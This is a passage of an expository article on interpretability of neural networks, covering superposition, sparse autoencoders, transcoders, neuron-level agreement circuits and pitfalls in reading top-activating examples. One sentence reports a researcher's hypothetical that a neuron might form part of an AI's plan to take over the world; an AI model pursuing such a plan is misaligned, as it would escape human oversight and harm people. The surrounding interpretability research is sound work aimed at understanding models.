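Picking the unit after seeing the results is risky because there are so many candidates that some may fit by chance. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, or about 459,000 in total. Suppose each neuron were on or off at random for each of 20 sentences labelled singular or plural. The chance that a given neuron would match the labels perfectly, or be their exact opposite, is about two in a million, so on average about one neuron in the model would do so by luck. The risk is greater with directions,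 which are weighted sums of coordinates. The model's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, and if there are fewer sentences than coordinates, some direction will almost always separate the sentences perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. So it's best to fix the kind of unit in advance and to test any particular unit on sentences that weren't used to select it.

### Why neurons have a claim to be natural units

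One advantage of an MLP neuron over an arbitrary direction is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, a ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so it changes the values (1, −1) to (1, 0). Rotating the values by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation therefore affects what the layer computes. Without the ReLU, the two rotations would cancel out.

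In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that a layer has a privileged basis if something in the architecture makes its individual coordinates special. The residual stream has at most a weak one. Attention and the MLPs read from the stream and write to it through weight matrices, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to compensate would give a model with exactly the same outputs. Coordinate 12 would then be a different direction, so there is little point in asking what coordinate 12 means.

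A privileged basis allows properties to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two neurons from the image classifier ResNet50, one highly active for lipstick and wild boars, and the other for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Both look polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, uses a stricter definition that requires both large activations for two distinct concepts and evidence that changing those activations affects the model's behaviour related to each concept. If the first neuron's activation on wild boars had no effect on the output, the neuron would not be polysemantic in this sense.

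### Three properties in two dimensions

For several years the leading explanation of such neurons was superposition, in which a layer represents more properties than it has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two coordinates could represent three properties by giving A the direction (1, 0), B the direction (−0.5, 0.87) and C the direction (−0.5, −0.87), each at 120 degrees to the others. The layer's state is the sum of the directions of the properties that are present. To read out a property, the next layer multiplies the state by that property's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results.

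| Properties present | State of the layer | Readouts for A, B, C | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one property is present, the readouts for the other two are wrong by −0.5, and the ReLU removes this error. When two are present, each reads at half its true strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the layer looks the same as when none are. Someone who inspected only the second coordinate would find it positive for B, negative for C and zero for A.

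Packing therefore pays if the properties rarely occur together. Suppose each is present with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the cost of a wrong readout is the square of its error. Two properties together cost 0.5, and all three cost 3, so the expected cost of packing is

$$3p^2(1-p)\cdot 0.5 + 3p^3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$$

The alternative is to store A and B exactly, one per coordinate, and always guess that C has its average value $p$, which gives an average squared error of $p(1-p)$. Packing all three gives a smaller error whenever $p$ is below one third. At $p = 0.05$, the error is about 0.004 with packing and 0.048 with C left out.

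Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained to compress 20 properties of decreasing importance into 5 numbers and then recover them. A linear network always stored the five most important properties and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at its output did the same when every property was always present. As the properties became rarer, the ReLU network stored more than five, at first by giving pairs of properties exactly opposite directions. The less important properties shared dimensions first. The same happened with 80 properties and 20 numbers. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

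If it does carry over, grammatical number should be a poor candidate for packing, because it matters in almost every English sentence. A mention of the Golden Gate Bridge would be a much better candidate because it is rare.

Researchers also disagree about which parts of a transformer would have superposition. In the experiment with 20 properties, no nonlinear function acts on the five numbers, so they resemble the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that something like superposition occurs in the stream but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, the stream has much more need for compression, and the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites a method for splitting up a model's weights that yielded fewer active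 MLP components than there are neurons. However, Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can compute absolute values on properties in superposition, so superposition in neurons is possible in at least some limited cases. Linsefors' argument is about whether it is worthwhile in a large model, and so far it rests more on theory than on measurement.

A neuron can look polysemantic without any superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. The properties may have directions at right angles that don't line up with the neurons, as with $h_1$ and $h_2$, which hold two properties in two dimensions with no interference. The code may be nonlinear, as with the neuron that held the product of sentence type and number. Or the network may build its representations compositionally, without features at all. A polysemantic neuron is therefore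 weak evidence of superposition.

### Finding directions with a second network

If the useful directions don't line up with neurons, an investigator needs some way to find them without knowing what they are. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active parts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations $x$ of one layer.
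2. Compute a longer list of numbers, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$, which often has several times as many entries as $x$.
3. Rebuild the activations as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}f + b_{pre}$.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

and repeat. The first term penalizes bad reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, so the autoencoder tries to describe each $x$ with few active entries. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each column of $W_{dec}$, which normally has length 1, is the direction of one dictionary feature. (Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.)

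Suppose only one of the three properties in the example is present at a time. A dictionary of the three true directions can rebuild every state exactly, and so can a dictionary of the two coordinates with separate entries for their positive and negative sides. The total activity is always 1 with the true directions, but with the coordinates it is 1 for A and 1.37 for B and C, so the penalty favours the true directions.

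The same penalty can favour the wrong dictionary entries. The layer with $h_1$ and $h_2$ has four states: (2, 0) for "the dogs", (0, 2) for "the keys", (0, −2) for "the dog" and (−2, 0) for "the key". A dictionary with entries for plural, singular, living and lifeless needs two active entries for each subject, with a total activity of 2.83. A dictionary with one entry for each combination, such as "plural living thing", needs one active entry, with an activity of 2, so the penalty would favour the combinations. No single entry would then stand for "plural", although the next layer computes it. A group of two entries would represent it instead.

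These four combinations are also the positive and negative poles of the two neurons. Each pole of $h_1$ has a short description, even though the neuron looked unreadable as a whole. The positive pole stands for plural living things and the negative pole for singular objects.

The method's first prominent success was *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which trained an autoencoder on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and extracted more than 4,000 features. Separate features responded to DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements, among other things. A human rater scored the features as much more interpretable than the neurons, without knowing which were which. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the same technique to an image classifier from 2014 and split some of its polysemantic neurons into clearer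 parts. Researchers then developed a related tool, the transcoder, which is trained to produce an MLP's output from its input through a wide layer with few active entries. A transcoder approximates the MLP's computation, whereas an autoencoder only reconstructs activations that the model has already computed.

Readable features alone don't show that a model has learned anything. Sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights score well on common measures, such as how accurately an automatic description predicts when a feature is active. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) includes sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations for random networks. It compares the field's position to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard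 analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of spots it tested.

One proposed reason is that text contains many rare properties in overlapping combinations, and that a random network largely preserves them. A random transformer still gives different activations for different words, so a feature for Hebrew text may reflect little more than the Hebrew in the input. A feature for subject number in "The keys to the cabinet" would be harder to explain this way, because nothing in random weights would give "keys", "dogs" and "children" a common direction that persisted through "to the cabinet". An investigator who finds a feature for plural subjects can check whether it depends on training by repeating the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model.

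Some researchers hoped that a dictionary with enough features would completely describe a network. That hope depends on the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that practically everything a network computes consists of features, each with its own direction. The weaker hypothesis, that many properties have directions, has much more support. An example that the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave in the 1970s is a problem for the strong version. A chess program's designer says that it thinks it should get its queen out early. This description predicts how the program plays, but no part of the program contains such a rule, because the habit results from all its rules together. A network may likewise have a regular behaviour that no unit corresponds to. Other properties may need more than one direction, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* allows a feature to be a curved surface in the space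 of activations as well as a line.

*Methodological disaster zone* points out that autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models.

### Agreement circuits made of neurons

By 2026, several groups had gone back to neurons. Arora and colleagues made the most direct comparison for subject-verb agreement, in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sets of sentence beginnings, from simple ones like "The parents" to ones structured like the running example, such as "The secretaries near the cars". They paired each beginning with one that differed in grammatical number. The score was the model's logit for the correct verb form minus its logit for the incorrect one (logits are the raw scores the model turns into probabilities).

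They used 300 pairs per set to estimate how much each unit contributes to this difference, and kept the units with the highest estimates as the circuit. They then tested each circuit on 40 other pairs in two ways. First they set every unit outside the circuit to its average value. A circuit is faithful, with a score of 1, if the model still prefers the correct verb as strongly as before. Then they set only the units in the circuit to their averages. A circuit is complete, with a score of 0, if this reduces the preference as much as averaging all the units of that kind does. The rest of the model ran as usual in both tests, so the scores cover only the part of agreement that depends on units of that kind.

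Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues suspect this is because the nonlinear function acts on the neurons, while the output mixes them and has no privileged basis. Earlier comparisons used the output coordinates, so they compared dictionary features with an unusually weak baseline.

With the usual method of estimating contributions, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than those made of dictionary features. A second method, RelP, eliminated this difference. It treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a constant for a given text, which makes the estimates less noisy and requires one backward pass through the network instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. That is a tiny fraction of the total, especially because each neuron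 is counted separately at each position in the text.

The result makes neurons a serious candidate for the unit when studying agreement, though it doesn't show that each of the 200 neurons means "the subject is plural". Some may respond only to certain nouns, and others may help choose between "is" and "are" once the model has identified the subject as singular or plural. The natural unit here could therefore be a group. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also found small groups involved in agreement, although groups of at most 128 neurons passed its tests on only 10.3 percent of new prompts.

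### Transcoder features that are neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (October 2026) suggested that neurons and learned features can lead to such similar circuits because many of the features are neurons. They compared the weights of each transcoder feature with those of every neuron pole, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as a neuron feature if its input and output weights both had a similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 to those of the same neuron.

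A study of 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion weights found that the neuron features formed a separate cluster in most of them. These features were a minority of each dictionary but were active more than ten times as often as other features. In the late layers of the Gemma models, they accounted for 57.9 percent of all feature activations in the smallest model and 82.8 percent in the largest. Early layers had far fewer.

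Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In transcoders with about a million features, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run, and about half of those were neuron features. In the smallest transcoders, with 32,000 features, neuron features made up more than three quarters of the matching features. A feature that disappears when the transcoder is retrained is a poor candidate for a unit of the model. Many of the other features had also stayed close to their random starting directions.

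In another of their experiments, they started the transcoder's features at the directions of neurons. The share of features with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent, with little loss in reconstruction. So the training objective allows dictionaries with very different numbers of neuron features, and the number depends partly on how the dictionary was trained. The stability across runs is better evidence for treating neurons as units than the raw share, because both runs started from random directions.

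Transcoders did better than neurons on narrow properties. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself 75.6 percent of the time, while neurons almost never were. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three polysemantic neurons in one layer, and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons isolated the colour. Neurons were as coherent as transcoder features at their strongest activations but noticeably less coherent over a broader range, so a description of a neuron should state the range of activations it covers.

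### Related offshoots or unrelated meanings

The same month, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the case against neurons had been mistaken from the start. He had helped make that case when he co-wrote the 2020 essay *Zoom In*, which proposed studying image networks neuron by neuron and made one polysemantic neuron famous. That neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

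Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reinterprets this neuron as a detector of a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car have in common. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it is active for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases matter more than the neat description, because "cats and cars" would not have predicted them. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron still detects both cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

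Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as an alternative to superposition, in which a neuron comes to detect new things by extending what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An observer who saw only the first and last stages would think that the neuron mixed two unrelated things. Under superposition, meanings share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so finding one doesn't help to find the others. It does help if the meanings developed from one another, as Cammarata proposes.

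Cammarata also withdraws the original example of superposition. *Zoom In* showed a car feature that seemed to spread across several dog neurons, as if the network had stored it there for later layers to recover. He now reports that nothing in the network reads that combination. Another argument comes from retraining InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the new version. Across versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things in the same neuron. This is good evidence about InceptionV1, but a language model has to store far more facts, and the pressure to pack them together could be greater.

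The newsletter thezvi quotes Cammarata's view that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". On this view, calling a neuron polysemantic often means that nobody has a good explanation of it yet. The reason could be poor tools, poor explanations made with those tools, a network that learned badly, related offshoots or actual superposition. In one case, a neuron responded to "pr", encoded characters in web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found that they contained words with "pr".

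Cammarata is right that the label depends on the observer's concepts, as $h_1$ also shows. But people who look long enough can find something in common between almost any two things, including lipstick and wild boars. A proposed common feature, like any description of a unit, should therefore predict how the neuron responds to new texts or images, including those that resemble its activating examples but leave it inactive.

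### How many neurons have one meaning?

Cammarata has audited two language models to estimate how many of their neurons have one main meaning. The older model, GPT-2 XL, has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI counted about 1.7 percent of them as interpretable, using automatic descriptions scored on how well they predicted activations. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500. In Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

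With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the 70 percent figure depends mostly on what counts as one main meaning. The 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable, as thezvi also points out. They come from different models and different standards, and one is a share of whole neurons while the other is a share of poles. Cammarata warns that the share depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. He considers the exact figure fairly unimportant and cares more about why several things share a neuron.

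Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also worries that making sense of part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a full understanding. In an example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active.

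Stricter definitions and better audits could answer the first objection. The second objection would remain even if every neuron had one clear meaning, because it concerns combinations and rare cases. Someone could know that a neuron's strong activations nearly always follow plural subjects and still not know what its weak activations do when combined with those of a hundred other neurons.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested the effect of weak activations in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's report of November 2026. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert layers (sets of MLPs, only some of which are active for any token), and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also grouped each neuron's activations into modes according to the role it plays in the model's circuits. Most neurons had a single mode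 or one that had much larger effects than the others, although some were polysemantic. These results make it reasonable to start with strong activations. But an average over ordinary text can hide the rare cases in which weak activations matter, which are the cases Nanda is worried about.

Whether a neuron seems to have one meaning also depends on whether the investigator looks at its inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron raises the probability of "John". Looking at outputs, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that contributed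 one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another would still pass this test, although most people would call it polysemantic.

Another option is to train models so that their units are easier to read. Arora and colleagues mention 2025 work by Leo Gao and others, who trained language models with most weights at zero so that each neuron has few connections. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is a milder case, since its architectural changes were originally meant to improve learning. Such models are useful for testing methods, but finding a clear number neuron in one of them wouldn't show that an ordinary model has one too.

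### A direction from labelled sentences

An investigator can calculate a direction for grammatical number without relying on neurons or a dictionary, because the property has known labels. The direction is the average activation after plural subjects minus the average after singular ones. This method also works in the residual stream, where there is little reason to treat single coordinates as units. In the worked example, with equal numbers of each kind of subject, the average is (1, 1) for plural subjects and (−1, −1) for singular ones. The difference is (2, 2), which weights $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally and so recovers the direction for number.

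The method needs sentences in which living things are equally common among singular and plural subjects. Suppose instead that three quarters of the plural subjects are living things and three quarters of the singular ones are objects. The averages become (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), and their difference is (3, 1). This direction measures $3h_1 + h_2$, which equals $4n + 2a$, so it responds to animacy half as strongly as to number. It still gives the right sign for every subject in the example, so accuracy alone would not reveal the mistake. The mistake is visible in the values, which are 6 for "the dogs" and only 2 for "the keys".

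## Looking at the texts that activate a unit

The most common way to find out what a unit responds to is to read the texts that activate it most. The investigator runs a large collection of text, called a corpus, through the model, records the unit's activation at every token and sorts the tokens by activation. They then read the top 10 or 20 tokens, each with some of the words before it, and guess what the tokens have in common. Finally, they look for counterexamples, which are tokens that fit the guess but don't activate the unit, or that activate it but don't fit the guess. This last step is the easiest to skip, because the top of the sorted list shows only tokens that activate the unit.

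Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, called their version of this method "top K contexts" and stated its main assumption, that high activation indicates importance.

The words before a highlighted token matter a lot when a unit tracks number agreement. A unit that tracks the plural subject through "The keys to the cabinet" should still be highly active at "cabinet", even though that noun is singular. Someone who saw only the highlighted tokens might conclude that the unit responds to furniture.

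### Quotation marks, line lengths and word endings

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel source code, then coloured the text by the value of individual memory cells. One cell was on inside quotation marks. Another started high at the beginning of each line and fell with each character until the next line break, so it tracked the length of the line. Others were on inside comments or inside the brackets after "if", and one rose with indentation depth.

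The quotation cell is the most similar to a number unit, since it has to hold a value until a later character changes it. Training could link an error to events at most 100 characters back, but the cell kept track of a quotation about 230 characters long. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on shorter passages and then generalize. That makes it unlikely that the cell had memorized particular passages. It might still respond to dialogue rather than to quotation marks, because most quoted text in a novel is dialogue. Testing the cell on dialogue without quotation marks, or on a quoted title, would distinguish these possibilities.

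In a blog post the same year, Karpathy estimated that about 5 percent of cells were interpretable and called many of the readings "slightly hand-wavy". One of the better examples was a cell in a model of Wikipedia's source text, where double square brackets enclose links. The cell was on inside links, but only after the second opening bracket. A near miss like the first bracket is more informative than another ten links, because it rules out the simpler description "on after an opening bracket".

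Kádár and colleagues trained two recurrent networks on the words of image captions, rather than on characters. One predicted the next word and the other predicted the features of the picture. In the picture network, one unit's strongest contexts were about home electronics. In the word network, one unit responded most strongly to a vehicle followed by a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving" and "watches cars racing". To look beyond the strongest contexts, they divided each unit's activations into bins, each holding 5 percent of the cases, and measured the mutual information between the bins and the context, described either by its words or by its grammatical relations. Mutual information was higher in the word network than in the picture network, and the gap was much larger for grammatical relations than for words, as one would expect if predicting the next word requires more grammar.

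Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, looked at the five strongest inputs for each of the 256 units in a character model of English Wikipedia. About 40 units had a pattern they could recognize. One responded to closing punctuation, and another to the beginnings of words that could continue with "-ion", such as "introdu". The most interesting, which they called the word unit, peaked at the ends of words, including words inside longer ones, such as "it" in "its" and "according" in "accordingly".

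The word unit could mark the end of a familiar string, or it could predict that a space comes next. The top five examples fit both readings, because a space usually follows a complete word. So Kementchedjhieva and Lopez compared the unit's activation with the probability that the model gave to a space, over the whole training text. The correlation was only 0.08, so a straight-line relation with the activation accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in that probability. The unit also didn't peak at a closing bracket, where a space is likely but no word has just ended. They concluded that it marks familiar strings.

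The figure is good evidence against the space reading, but it is oddly low for the reading they prefer. Suppose a space follows one character in six, and an on-off unit is on at all of these characters and at equally many inside words. Its correlation with whether a space follows would still be about 0.63. Perhaps the real unit varies a lot between its peaks, or has both positive and negative peaks that partly cancel (the ranking used absolute values). Either way, the five strongest inputs summarise its behaviour poorly.

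Some separate evidence favours the familiar-strings explanation. A classifier trained on the model's hidden layer found 63 percent of the boundaries inside words when the part before the boundary could end a word, as in "drink+ing", but only 34 percent when it could not, as in "dis+like". However, the classifier used the whole layer, not just the one unit.

### The same unit on different corpora

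While looking for meaningful units, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most activate a unit can show a convincing pattern in one dataset and a different, equally convincing one in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they fed sentences to BERT and recorded the 768 coordinates of its final layer for each sentence. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated coordinate 221 asked about the meaning of a song. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and reported a historical event. Among sentences from novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

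To see how common this was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences had been chosen.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a single coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Coordinates had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four corpora. Random directions also looked just as meaningful as coordinates, which is a more serious problem. This is less surprising for these coordinates, which are in the residual stream, than it would be for MLP neurons.

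Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, corpora are narrow, and a simple classifier could tell from the activations which corpus a sentence came from. Second, sentences with similar activations tend to have similar topics. If each sentence is a point in the space of activations, the points furthest along any direction often lie close together, so they share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to that topic. Third, annotators differ in how many patterns they find. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 patterns in 25 directions.

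A few unusual texts can also appear near the top of many lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the ten strongest examples for 56 of the 768 coordinates. Such outliers aren't the main explanation for the illusion, since it persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10 percent of the sentences. It is still easy to check whether a unit's best examples are also the best examples for dozens of others.

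Some directions kept their meaning across corpora, though most patterns that looked reliable in one corpus did not hold in all four. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus into fifths by activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each fifth. Within a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30 percent of the coordinate-token pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It did so in all four corpora for 1.9 percent of the pairs, compared with almost none expected by chance.

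The texts that activate an MLP neuron most strongly can also be misleading. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the smallest Pythia model, one of a family of openly released language models. The neuron reliably separated the phrase "prime factors" from other uses of the two words, but it was also active for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples would have concluded that the neuron detects part of a German word. Using a larger corpus does not fix this, because it adds more extreme cases, which may be even less typical.

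### Precision and recall

Suppose an investigator runs 1,000,000 tokens through a model, and 50,000 of them are plural nouns. The unit is active on 10,000 tokens. The 20 tokens that activate it most strongly are all plural nouns, so the investigator calls it a plural-noun unit. The full counts follow.

| | Plural nouns | Other tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
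| Unit inactive | 44,000 | 946,000 | 990,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of the unit's active cases that have the property, and recall is the share of the cases with the property on which the unit is active:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{6{,}000}{10{,}000} = 60\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{6{,}000}{50{,}000} = 12\%$$

The unit is certainly related to plural nouns, which are twelve times as common among its active cases as in the text as a whole. But it does not activate on 88 percent of plural nouns, and 40 percent of the tokens that activate it are something else. The top 20 cases, all plural nouns, are not representative of the active cases, because a random sample of 20 would have only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of being all plural nouns.

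Precision and recall can also suggest a better description. Low precision with high recall may mean that the unit responds to something broader than the proposed property, or to several things. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower. Gurnee and colleagues found examples of both in a larger Pythia model. One neuron was active on all the passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles that modify nouns. Another was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives. Both groups are regular enough to describe, though neither is a standard grammatical category.

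In the invented case, the investigator should read the 4,000 exceptions. If many of them are tokens like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet", the unit may represent whether the subject is singular or plural, in which case "plural noun" was the wrong guess. If they are mostly plural pronouns and words like "several", the unit may respond to any sign of plurality.

Precision and recall both depend on where the investigator sets the threshold for "active", and precision also depends on the mix of texts. The invented unit is active on 12 percent of plural nouns and 0.42 percent of other tokens, so on a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision would be about 97 percent instead of 60 percent. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that scored above 0.95 as a detector of scientific paper titles, on a measure combining precision and recall, even though titles made up less than half of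 its activations in the raw counts. The rest were section headings, which barely affected the score because they are rare among randomly chosen tokens that aren't titles.

### Sampling the whole range

The simplest remedy is to read examples from every level of activation. In the invented case, the 1,000 strongest activations might include 990 plural nouns, the next 4,000 might include 3,200, and the weakest 5,000 only 1,810. The total is still 6,000, but the investigator can now see that the description is right for 99 percent of the strongest activations and 36 percent of the weakest. A description limited to the top band would be accurate but would cover only 2 percent of the plural nouns.

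Showing more of the top examples helps a little. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used a model to judge neurons in image networks and found that fewer neurons seemed to have a single meaning when the model was given more images. The estimates started to stabilize at around 20 images. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a method in which a machine writes descriptions from 15 examples drawn at random from a unit's 1,000 strongest. For the invented unit, all 15 would still come from the band where the description is 99 percent right.

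To estimate recall, the investigator needs a different sample, one of plural nouns collected without regard to whether they activate the invented unit, and can then count how many do. With 200 plural nouns, the investigator would expect about 24 active cases, which is enough to tell a recall of 12 percent from one of 50 percent. Twenty random tokens on which the unit is inactive would include about one plural noun, too few to estimate how many the unit misses.

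A unit's top examples are weak evidence of a preference if they activate it barely more than usual, so *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), which studies an image classifier, compares each strong activation with the neuron's median. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes seven neurons in a language model that are active on 79 to 91 percent of tokens. One of them is active on words like "and" and "but" in the middle of a clause and inactive at the boundaries between clauses. For a neuron like that, the tokens that leave it inactive are more informative than the 20 that activate it most.

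### Minimal pairs

The two texts in a minimal pair differ in only one property. With four versions of the running example, the investigator can change the subject and the last noun separately. The activations here are invented values for the last word.

| | Last noun singular | Last noun plural |
|---|---|---|
| Subject singular | "The key to the cabinet": 0.2 | "The key to the cabinets": 0.6 |
| Subject plural | "The keys to the cabinet": 1.3 | "The keys to the cabinets": 1.5 |

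Making the subject plural raises the activation by 1.1 or 0.9 (1.0 on average), and making the last noun plural raises it by 0.4 or 0.2 (0.3 on average). The unit therefore responds mainly to whether the subject is plural. A list of its strongest activations would have been full of sentences in which both nouns were plural, and these can't show which noun matters more.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights on 67 English constructions. For each construction they used 1,000 minimal pairs, each with a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. They recorded the residual stream at the last token and selected the 1 percent of coordinates whose absolute activation differed most clearly between the two kinds of sentence. When they made the selection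 separately on two halves of the pairs, 63 to 95 percent of the selected coordinates were the same, depending on the construction. When they used only grammatical sentences and labeled half of them ungrammatical, the overlap was about 1 percent. Setting the selected coordinates to zero lowered the models' accuracy on unseen pairs by an average of 7.6 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for random coordinates, but the effect ranged from 0.8 percent in one model to 20.9 percent in another.

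Different kinds of agreement also shared coordinates. The coordinates selected for subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement ("these keys") and agreement between a pronoun and the word it refers to overlapped with one another by 15 to 23 percent, but with those selected for other constructions by only 6 to 8 percent. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take this as evidence that agreement is a real category inside the models. However, the agreement coordinates also overlapped by 13 percent with those selected when a noun or verb was swapped for a less suitable one, which leaves the grammar intact. This is close to the lowest overlap between kinds of agreement, so some of these coordinates may respond to anything unexpected.

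The choice of pair also limits what this method can find. "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is" differ only in the verb, so a coordinate that depended on the subject's number but not on the verb would have the same value in both. Comparing them finds coordinates that respond to an agreement error. To find one that represents the subject's number, the investigator has to vary the subject, as in the table.

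### The calibrated concept profile

Minimal pairs written from one template keep the surrounding text so uniform that the result may hold only for that template. In a sample of real text, so many things vary that the investigator can't describe what was sampled. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) proposes a compromise for measuring how strongly each neuron responds to a named concept. Wilam demonstrated it on Python constructs, using OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that was trained on code and has 147,456 MLP neurons.

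To declare the population of prompts, the investigator lists everything around the concept that can vary. For a "for" loop, this includes variable names, nesting, prompt length and nearby statements. A program then generates prompts in which each of these varies at the rate found in a reference corpus (here, 253,398 Python files), and logs every choice so that others can tell exactly which population the result describes.

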